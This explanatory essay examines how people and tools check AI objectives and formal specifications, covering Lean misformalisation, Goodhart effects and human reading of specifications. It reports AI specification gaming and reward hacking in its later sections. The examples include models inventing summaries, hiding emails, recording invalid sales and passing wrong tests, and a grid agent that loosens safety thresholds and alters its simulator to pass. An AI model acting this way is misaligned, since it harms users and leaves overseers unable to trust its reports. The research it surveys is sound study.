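The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, on problem 124, and within hours it produced a proof that Lean accepted.

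The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of a few given whole numbers, called bases, with each power of each base used at most once. Each base must be at least 3, and the sum of 1/(*d* − 1) over all the bases *d* must be at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet these conditions, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

Erdős posed two versions of the problem, and Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists both in Lean. In the easier one, the powers start at *d*⁰, so each base contributes a 1. In the harder one, from *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996), they start at *d* or a higher power, so there are no 1s. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

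The 1s make a great difference because of Brown's criterion. If the available numbers are listed in increasing order, starting with 1, and none is larger than one plus the sum of those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. The entries before 16 add up to 26, so 16 is well below the limit of 27.

The general proof is short. Let *x* be the next power in the list. The powers of a base *d* that are smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Over all the bases, the total is at least (*x* − 1) times the sum of 1/(*d* − 1), which is at least 1 by assumption. The earlier entries therefore add up to at least *x* − 1, as the criterion requires. Without the 1s, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9. It fails the criterion at the first entry, and no sum of its entries equals 1, 2, 5 or 6. The short proof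 therefore no longer works, though these small gaps don't settle the harder question, which is only about large numbers.

The difference came out in a public discussion thread started by Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. About forty minutes after the first post, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right. About two and a half hours later, Bloom explained that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two little-known problem collections from 1997. But it was the easier version, and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, wrote that Erdős had left out "a key hypothesis" and that nobody noticed until Alexeev used Aristotle.

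Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation, but most of the fault lay in the source. The Lean statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, as Firsching and colleagues report, though Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Otherwise the statement followed what Erdős wrote in 1997. A reader who compared the two line by line could have caught the extra assumption, but would have needed to know the 1996 paper to find the missing condition.

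It is also unclear what Erdős meant. Bloom thought Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but called this speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have meant what he wrote.

### How common are the errors?

Published counts are easy to misread. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five Lean benchmarks and their forks, about 10,000 statements in all. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, and 398 of these came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a set of contradictory assumptions. It is tempting to divide and conclude that 47% of the statements are suspect and 4% are certainly faulty, but neither figure is an error rate:

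- The datasets overlap. One benchmark, miniF2F, appears in seven versions, so a single flaw can count seven times.
- A finding is only a warning, for example that a statement divides by something that might be zero. On one benchmark, a language model dismissed 35% of the warnings as harmless without losing any confirmed error.
- One statement can set off several checkers.
- About half of the certified cases appear to come from a single benchmark, ProverBench, which entered statements as axioms. A prover can then cite the statement as already proved. This is a serious flaw in a test, but the statement itself may mean what it should.
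- The checkers cannot tell whether a statement matches the original problem, so they miss many dropped conditions and wrong concepts.

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) report in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* that the Formal Conjectures collection had merged 511 fixes to its 3,604 statements by 2 October 2026. That is about 14 fixes per 100 statements, but the share of statements with errors may differ, because some needed several fixes and contributors can fix only the errors they find.

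A better estimate comes from Firsching and colleagues, who audited 100 statements from the collection and found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven had shifted in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. The rate may be higher for research problems, since 43 of the 100 were simple tests or basic facts about definitions.

Firsching and colleagues also sorted 291 fixed errors by cause, using a different count from Browning's. In 87% of cases, the formulator had mistranslated a clear source. Another 8% came from unstated conventions, and about 5% from mistakes in the source. The last two shares are probably too low, because someone who knows Lean but not the subject can spot a mistranslation more easily than a missing convention.

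Careful experts make these errors too. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems from 50 papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and then reviewed each one in depth. AI systems later found mistakes in 11 of the Lean versions. They also found assumptions missing from seven of the published papers. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log *ℓ*, which cannot be right when *ℓ* is 1, because log 1 is 0. Most of these omissions are trivial, and a specialist would fill them in without thinking, but a formal statement that copies one is false.

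Agarwal and colleagues provide the most direct measurement for current models. They asked models to write formal specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Each specification had to be correct on every official test and on "hacks", which are test cases that contestants wrote to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models managed 51% to 58%, and open models 21% to 26%. Some failed specifications left out assumptions about the input, while others accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve correctly in code.

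These results date from May 2026, and newer models may well do better. But success here means only that no test exposed a fault, and the measured success rates fell as Agarwal and colleagues added tests. Contest problems also state their input limits and include worked examples, unlike most everyday requests.

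## How much harm does a small error do once the objective is optimised?

An objective can match the principal's intent in almost every ordinary case and still lead to a bad result. An optimiser looks for the outcome that scores highest, which may be a rare one that scores well only because of an error in the objective. The number of errors therefore does not show how much damage they do.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a system can answer a question in three ways, A, B or C. The score should measure how acceptable an answer is, but it also rewards an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of.

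| Answer | How often the system gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the system's usual answers, the score correlates strongly with acceptability (about 0.88), but the worst answer, C, has the highest score. Optimisation makes the system always give C, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4. Someone who checked 20 of the usual answers would have a two-in-three chance of never seeing C.

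This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with later rewording it and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

A checker therefore has to test an objective on the outcomes that optimisation will produce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressure it will guide. If there are only three answers, a checker can read the one that scores highest. But nobody can list every possible molecule or program, so finding the top scorers may require running the optimiser.

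### When the objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a principal who values several attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The AI system's objective covers only some of these attributes, and the system raises its score on that objective as far as it can.

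Suppose the principal values two things, *x* and *y*, and their true value is ln *x* + ln *y*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the last. The sum *x* + *y* can be at most 10, and the objective counts only *x*.

| *x* (the score) | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Until it reaches (8, 2), the system can use spare resources, so it raises *x* without reducing *y*. Someone who checked the results at every whole-number value of *x* from 2 to 8 would see the score and the true value rise together, and would reasonably approve the objective. After that, each additional unit of *x* reduces *y* by one unit. At (8, 2), a small increase in *x* adds value at a rate of 1/8, while the matching decrease in *y* removes it at a rate of 1/2. By the time *x* reaches about 9.58, the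 true value to the principal has fallen back to 1.39. The system never reaches the best split, (5, 5), which is worth 3.22.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with any objective that omits an attribute, provided that two conditions hold. Choose any level of true value *u*, however low. The conditions are:

- For every choice of *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* is *compact*. Roughly, no attribute can grow or shrink forever while the state remains both possible and worth at least *u*.
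- An omitted attribute can fall low enough before it reaches its minimum.

A system that maximises its score will then bring the true value down to *u* or below. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee. Without it, a system can maximise some incomplete objective while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The theorem holds because a system can always beat the highest score available among the possible states worth at least *u*. One of those states has the highest score because the set is compact. Removing a little of the omitted attribute from that state and spending the freed resource on something the objective counts raises the score, because the objective ignores the loss. The new state must be worth less than *u*, since it scores higher than every state worth *u* or more. A system that keeps raising its score will therefore end up among states worth less than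 *u*. In the example, the highest-scoring state worth at least 0 is about (9.90, 0.10), and any further gain in *x* makes the value negative. The theorem allows attributes to fall far below zero. Here the logarithm has the same effect, because ln *y* falls without limit as *y* approaches zero.

The harm depends on both conditions. If *y* could not fall below 1, the system would stop at (9, 1) and leave the principal better off than at the start. If the true value were simply *x* + *y*, the objective would do no harm, even though it would still be incomplete. The value would rise from 4 to 10 and stay there, because each unit taken from *y* would be worth just as much in *x*.

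Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to require the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Starting from (2, 2), the system would then stop at (8, 2), with a value of 2.77. But this constraint also forbids good trades, such as moving from (2, 8), which is also worth 2.77, towards (5, 5). Someone also has to know which attributes to hold constant, and a principal who could list all the omitted ones might have put them in the objective.

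The other remedy is to update the objective during the run. At (8, 2), a person could notice that *y* has become scarce and switch the objective to *y*, which would send the system back towards (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updates improve the true value if the person picks the attributes that currently matter most, the system wastes no resources, and it moves slowly enough for the person to react. This slows the system down and requires the person's attention. If the system might waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss. SAGA's comparison with fixed objectives gives a practical example of updating, in which revised objectives restored some of the drug-likeness lost under the fixed ones.

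### Small errors with large and small effects

An objective can also fail badly when it includes everything but gives one thing the wrong weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that waits for an opportunity, passes through an intermediate step with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and then has to wait again. If the goal's reward is 20 and each wait lasts 100 steps on average, repeating this cycle earns about 0.19 per step.

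Now suppose the objective gives the intermediate step +1 instead of −1, because people see it as progress. The agent can score 1 per step by staying there forever, compared with about 0.21 per step for completing the cycle, so it stays. The principal then loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result. This kind of failure requires a goal the agent can reach only rarely and a step towards it that the agent can easily repeat. The simulated agent that walked in circles to collect its bonus for forward steps was in a similar position.

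*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score can exceed the true value by the same amount everywhere and still rank every outcome correctly, so an error of this kind makes no difference. The size of an error therefore matters less than whether optimisation favours the outcomes where the error is large. This happened in one case the paper describes, where a revised prompt raised the measured agreement of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording, but the model became no better at identifying defects.

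Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall. They generated small simulated worlds, chose a true reward at random, and made proxies by mixing it with another random reward in varying proportions. As they optimised the proxies harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rate may differ for objectives that people or language models write, because those are not random mixtures.

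Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically, and the *x* and *y* example works the same way. The system first moves in the direction the proxy rewards. When it reaches a limit on what is possible, such as *x* + *y* = 10, it moves along that limit, which continues to raise the proxy but may lower the true reward. Such a drop is less likely if the proxy and the true reward point in nearly the same direction.

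### Can anyone locate the breaking point beforehand?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can. They begin with what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the common belief that training produces a system that satisfies its objective. They give three reasons why it fails:

- The model may be unable to represent the best solution exactly.
- Its training data are only a sample of the situations it will face.
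- Training stops before it finds the best solution available.

The objective also differs from the developer's intent, because human preferences are too vague and context-dependent to write down in full. Strong optimisation can turn these gaps into serious harm. Nobody can calculate in advance how much optimisation would do this, because the answer depends on the true goal, which nobody can express mathematically. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, and that without one they risk losing control of their systems.

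The first premise is right about trained models, but little follows from it alone. A system can miss the exact optimum harmlessly, and missing it may even help. In the *x* and *y* example, a system that stops at 8 fails to maximise its objective but serves the principal better than one that reaches 9.9. The premise is also about training, not checked results. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof satisfies the formal statement however imperfectly the prover was trained.

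The premise that objectives always miss part of the intent is convincing for systems meant to satisfy human preferences in general, but much less convincing for a precisely stated theorem.

The weakest premise is that serious harm is the likely default. Maier and colleagues base it on work by Majka and El-Mhamdi and on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). Both works treat the score as the true value plus an error. If the true value and the error both follow bell curves and the true value varies more, selecting higher scores keeps raising the true value. For example, if the two are independent and the true value has four times the variance of the error, each extra point of score adds about 0.8 points of true value on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, even though the correlation between score and true value disappears among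 the highest scores.

The result changes if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve. The highest scores then come mostly from extreme errors. If those errors are unrelated to the true value, the true value falls back towards its average, and further optimisation is useless but not harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a case in which optimisation does harm because large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. In this case a lighter tail made the true value fall faster, so the tail alone doesn't determine the harm.

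Shared resources are a reason to expect such a link in practice, because a system that takes resources from *y* to raise *x* increases the error and lowers the true value at the same time. But the link has to be shown for each particular objective. Maier and colleagues describe serious harm only as a plausible default.

Early results can be a poor guide to the point at which optimising a flawed objective starts to do harm, even when researchers know which exploits to look for. *Reward hacking indicators*, a report from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to predict how often a model would exploit its reward from its behaviour early in training. The early estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

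Still, developers can stop optimisation before the true reward falls if they can put an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A rule from Karwowski and colleagues uses this bound to halt optimisation once the proxy gains too little from each further change in behaviour. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If developers underestimate the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

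Another option is to watch during the run for the point where a higher score stops meaning a higher true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) does this by tracking the correlation between the two over a moving window. The method requires true judgements throughout the run, which may be expensive, and it gives a warning only after the score and the true reward have begun to diverge. In the *x* and *y* example, the monitor would detect no problem until the system had passed (8, 2).

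Unless someone can locate the breaking point, nobody can be sure that a proposed limit lies below it. The argument is therefore a good reason for caution, but it does not establish where to set the limit.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a stronger case for limits in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study fixed objectives that judge only outcomes, and derive how much information about the principal's preferences such an objective must contain, at minimum, for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. The minimum rises as safe outcomes become rarer and as it becomes harder to predict which outcomes will be attainable. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

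Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because people and AI models constantly generalise from one case to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, but still assume that knowing the value of one group gives no information about the value of another.

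Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective penalises outages and requires the code to pass simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that nobody could list every such trick beforehand, so adding constraints one at a time would not be enough.

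They also prove that an imperfect objective can do some good if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. But a limited agent may be unable to do things that people don't know how to do, and getting an agent to do those things is a main reason for judging it on outcomes.

### Specification gaming in reasoning models

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested how often AI models exploit a flawed objective in ordinary-looking work. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. The researchers built eight settings, each with a way to score well that the user or developer would not want.

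| Setting | How a model can game it |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Gives the feedback link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones |
| Data entry | Invents a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hides an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Meets its quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy coding problems | Writes code that passes every test, including one that is wrong |
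| Hard coding problems | Does the same on harder problems |
| Multiple choice, known scoring | Picks a wrong answer because the grader will reward it |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picks a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced these, so the ranking may no longer hold.

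The effect of training may last longer than the ranking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average rise was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones. The training had included many maths and coding problems.

Some of this increase may reflect greater ability. Before the extra training, models sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks, such as data entry, to be able to cheat. Testing an objective with a weaker model could therefore miss a flaw that a stronger one would exploit. More reasoning effort also raised the rate for all six models in that comparison, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of them.

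Reinforcement learning does not always lead models to game their reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that, across many training set-ups, open models learned to exploit the reward very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried two simple remedies. Where the task was impossible to complete honestly, they gave the model permission to skip it or stop. In data entry, this cut gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well on the coding problems. Overall, it greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but the other models' rates stayed about the same or rose slightly.

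The other remedy was to tell the model not to use the particular exploit. This lowered the overall rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell only a little on the coding problems. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* similarly reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning sometimes exploited a hint despite increasingly emphatic instructions not to. Such instructions also require someone to know about the exploit in advance. The researchers had built the flaws themselves, but a principal cannot warn the model about a flaw they have overlooked.

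## How well do people judge an objective by reading it?

The main argument for having people read an objective is that it can be far shorter than the work that meets it. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a question about quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. AI models found the proof and Lean checked it. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) takes almost 60 pages to present the proof, while *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) states the conjecture in one sentence.

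The conjecture concerns polynomials in *n* variables, each 0 or 1, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The *degree*, *d*, is the largest number of variables in any one term. The *influence* of a variable is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips. The conjecture is that some variable has an influence of at least (*v*/*d*)^*c*, where *v* is the variance of the polynomial's value over all inputs and *c* is a fixed number. Turturean proves it with *c* = 7.

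A reader can test this sentence with an example, without following the proof. The average of *n* variables is a polynomial of degree 1, and flipping one variable changes it by 1/*n*, so every influence is 1/*n*². If the bound left out the variance and were just (1/*d*)^*c*, the theorem would imply an influence of at least 1, which is false whenever *n* is more than 1. The variance is 1/(4*n*), so the correct bound is (1/(4*n*))⁷, which is well below 1/*n*².

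Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture but believed it, because it had a Lean certificate and because experts had already worked through the argument, which Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) had explained in *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*. He had reason to value the certificate. In 2019, two mathematicians announced a 19-page proof that he thought looked "very approachable and clear" (*The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*), but they later withdrew it.

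### What the reader has to trust

Lean does not check that the formal statement matches the conjecture Aaronson and Ambainis published. The project's notes leave that check to a human reader, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026).

That reader has to check the definitions as well as the sentence. Suppose a Lean file defined "degree" as the number of variables in the whole polynomial, instead of the number in its largest term. The main statement would look the same but would be easy to prove, because the influences of the *n* variables always add up to at least 4*v*, so at least one must be 4*v*/*n* or more. Nothing suggests that the real file contains this mistake, but a person who read only the final theorem could not notice it.

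*Comparator*, a page on Reservoir, the site that catalogues Lean packages, describes a tool for checking proofs from an untrusted source. The principal supplies a file with the statement, and the AI system supplies a file with the statement and a proof. The tool confirms that the two statements match, that the proof uses only the axioms the principal allows, and that Lean accepts it. This guarantee holds only if Lean's core checker is sound and the principal can trust the statement file and everything it imports.

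The guarantee is weaker when the AI system supplies part of the statement. For example, a principal might leave a blank meant for "true" or "false" and ask for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills it. The system could fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. The documentation therefore requires a further check of whatever the system fills in, possibly by a person.

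Some projects divide the work this way. In Reservoir's *Clawristotle*, a person chooses the theorem, fixes the definitions and audits the final statement, while AI agents write the Lean code. One theorem that can be stated in a single line needed 5,061 lines of code. This division saves people a lot of work, provided they are good at specifying and checking the statement.

### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

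Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) report the main experiment on this question in *STL*. The title is short for signal temporal logic, a notation engineers use to set conditions on what a robot does over time. G[0,20] before a condition means it must hold at every moment from 0 to 20, and F[0,20] means it must hold at some moment in that period. Researchers often describe such specifications as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, but nobody other than the authors had tried to interpret the specifications in any of them.

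The study's 62 participants included volunteers from the general public and researchers from formal methods groups, who work on mathematical specifications and proofs. Only 13 counted as familiar with formal methods. All participants received instructions and practice questions with feedback, and they earned more for correct answers.

Each participant then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. Each case showed the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, a blue agent had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into red agents, which never moved. Participants had to decide whether *every* plan that met the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed blue to lose.

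Suppose the blue agent starts at home, and the specification is:

F[0,20](at the flag) and F[0,20](at home) and G[0,20](away from red agents)

The specification is invalid because it never requires the agent to be home *after* reaching the flag. The agent is already at home at time 0, so it could meet all three conditions by walking to the flag and staying there. Readers may miss this because the plan they naturally picture, fetching the flag and returning, also meets the conditions. One repair is to nest one condition inside the other, as in F[0,10](at the flag and F[0,10](at home)), which requires the agent to reach home within ten steps of being at the flag.

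Participants saw the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with each condition on its own line, and a decision tree. On average they judged 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among three answers would average 33%, but answering "valid" every time would average 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

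Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28) and the familiar participants' scores varied widely. The familiar participants were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. More educated participants did better in the main analysis, but a separate test of that relationship was not statistically significant. Neither the format nor the complexity of the specification made a significant difference.

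### The bias towards approving

Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. To check whether a specification also allowed blue to lose, they would have had to look for losing plans.

This bias does little harm when the objective is right. Suppose a reader checks 100 objectives, of which 20 are wrong. She approves 72 of the 80 good ones and 12 of the 20 bad ones, so she judges 80 correctly. A second reader also judges 80 correctly, but he rejects all 20 bad objectives and 20 of the good ones. The principal loses some time because someone has to look at those 20 good objectives again, whereas the first reader's mistakes send 12 bad objectives to an optimiser, which may find exactly the outcomes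 they wrongly allow. Approving everything would also be right 80 times out of 100, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of check.

A later experiment from the same laboratory tested whether training could reduce the difficulty. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *STL*, compared participants who received active learning, a standard teaching method, with a group that received active learning plus feedback and a group that received neither. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The group that received neither did about as well as the others, with no significant difference among the three, so active learning doesn't explain why accuracy was higher than 45%.

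Siu and colleagues had proposed other remedies. One is a display that has readers choose the valid specification from several, so that they cannot simply approve what they see. Another is to show examples of the behaviour that a specification allows. A third is to train people to find ways of breaking rules, as auditors do. These are sensible ideas, but neither experiment tested them.

The 45% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often people would misjudge real objectives, because the task was new to everyone and mistakes had no serious consequences. Siu and colleagues decline to apply the number to working robots. The direction of the errors is the more useful finding, especially since people with more training also erred in that direction.

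### Readers who know the notation

Several earlier studies tested people who had learned a formal language. Siu and colleagues describe Vinter's experiments with computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language. They often relied on habits from everyday language, such as treating a case as relevant because it used the same words as a rule. They also tended to approve what they read. Years of experience predicted accuracy best, while short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students correctly answered 89% of questions about symbols, 79% of those about logical implications and 63% of those about incomplete operations.

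Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) studied linear temporal logic, a relative of the notation in the capture-the-flag game. Students and researchers misunderstood some of its basic operators, including "finally" and "until". The everyday meanings of such words can mislead. "The light is red until it is green" suggests that the red light goes out when the green one comes on, but the corresponding formula allows both to stay on. People also overlooked operators or added ones that weren't there. They made many mistakes turning English into formulas, but generally did well turning formulas into English.

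In another task, trained readers judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, as expected, since these readers had training, only one sequence to consider and two possible answers. The readers again seemed to have more trouble with sequences that didn't satisfy the formula than with those that did.

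### A strong specification for an empty list

Experts also approve specifications that are too weak. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It had two conditions:

- Every element of the result appears in both lists.
- No element appears twice in the result.

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but, like the earlier sorting specification, it accepts a program that always returns an empty list. For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], it accepts [2,3], but also [2], [3] and []. A small correction would require an element to appear in the result *if and only if* it appears in both lists.

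A method from *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) exposed the fault by replacing correct outputs with altered ones and counting how many the specification rejects. Across the whole evaluation, this method found five problems that human labelling had missed: three specifications with the wrong label and two inconsistent ones that came from copying and pasting.

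Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, offer a broader check of human labels. They call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some input, and strong if it always allows exactly one. To prove weakness, they look for a second program that passes verification but gives a different output from the original. They settled the question for 218 specifications that people had already labelled:

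| | Proved strong | Proved weak |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled it strong | 166 | 19 |
| People labelled it weak | 1 | 32 |

People labeled 19 of the 51 weak specifications as strong, but only one of the 167 strong ones as weak. That last label was defensible because the single output the specification allowed for each input was wrong for the task.

The 19 cases may not all be serious mistakes. Silva and colleagues' definition of weakness doesn't account for the user's intent, and accepting more than one output is sometimes harmless. For example, the corrected specification for common elements would still count as weak because it accepts both [2,3] and [3,2]. But when a task has only one right answer, a proof of weakness shows that the specification fails to capture the task.

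Expert reading looks more useful in *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used AI models to write Lean specifications for 3,037 programming problems. Each specification had two versions of its postcondition, one that described the correct outputs and one that a computer could run on test cases. For every problem, the researchers proved that the two versions agree on all valid inputs. The proof attempts exposed errors in 31 problems that had already passed the tests and the AI judges.

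A proof that the two versions agree cannot reveal a misreading they share, so experts also compared every part of 300 problems with the original descriptions. They found errors in 21 problems, and nine of the errors were shared misreadings.

Expert reading can catch errors that tests, AI judges and one kind of proof miss. But it doesn't catch everything, since a later attempt to prove the reference programs correct exposed an error in one more problem. Nobody knows how often the reviewers overlooked a misreading shared by a program and its specification, because the later proofs compared those two with each other and not with the original descriptions. The mathematicians who reviewed their own Lean versions of *Annals* theorems also missed mistakes that AI systems found.

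The reviewers in the *AUXSPEC* study had some advantages over the capture-the-flag participants. They knew the language, they were looking for errors, and they had a full written description of each problem to compare with the specification. A principal who reads an AI system's scoring function may have none of these.

### What would plain language fix?

A natural response to these results is to have the AI system present its objective in plain English, which would remove the barrier of *notation*. A person who doesn't know what G[0,20] means can't judge a formula that contains it, and many of the capture-the-flag participants said they preferred the English version.

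However, they were no more accurate with the English versions. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit, and the English versions translated the formulas piece by piece, so a better explanation might help more. But the result fits what Greenman and colleagues found. Their participants could usually put a formula into English, but judging an objective also requires working out which results would satisfy it. In the flag example, "at some time the agent is at home" is clear English, but the reader still has to realise that time 0 counts.

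An objective written in plain language can still be too long to check well, and it may be longer than the original. A summary would be shorter but might leave out the error. There is little evidence on the effect of length. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, but their specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and errors rose slightly with complexity even in that range. An AI system's scoring code can run to hundreds of lines, and no experiment covered here used anything of comparable length.

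*Missing context* is a different problem, because a reader may understand every word of an objective without knowing the fact that makes it wrong. Erdős problem 124 was originally written in ordinary mathematical English, and that version also lacked the condition that made the problem hard. Similarly, a user could read a clear description of the payment module and still not know that timed-out payments usually go through. For a reward function, the missing fact is often how the weights will affect the ranking. Most readers who are told in English that a molecule loses 0.12 points for each morpholine ring won't know whether that is enough to change which molecule scores highest.

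The hardest thing for a reader may be noticing what an objective leaves out. Both conditions in the common-elements specification are true of every correct answer, so a reader who checks them one by one will find nothing to object to, even when they are written in English. Experts who write specifications for real systems have the same difficulty. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. The original program did so anyway, but when other researchers disabled the part that filtered out repeated requests, the faulty program still passed verification.

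A plain-language version could help readers notice missing requirements if they also had a complete list to compare it with, but many principals never write one. It may be easier to show them a result that the objective accepts, such as the empty list. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) starts from the idea that people who cannot write a temporal formula may still be able to judge whether a particular behaviour is acceptable.

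## Can people check an objective by judging cases?

People can also check an objective without reading it. They decide which particular results are acceptable, or which of two is better, and then check whether the objective matches their judgments. Someone who can't follow the common-elements specification can still see that an empty list is the wrong answer for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4]. If the specification accepts the empty list, they know that it is missing something.

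The person judges only a few of the cases the objective will cover, so how well the check works depends largely on which cases they see.

### Right answers and altered answers

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* defines two measures of a specification, using tests that each pair an input with a correct output. A specification is *sound* if it accepts the correct output in every test. To measure *completeness*, a tool alters the correct outputs and calculates the fraction of altered outputs that the specification rejects. Neither measure is enough alone, because a specification can be sound by accepting everything or have a completeness of 1 by rejecting everything.

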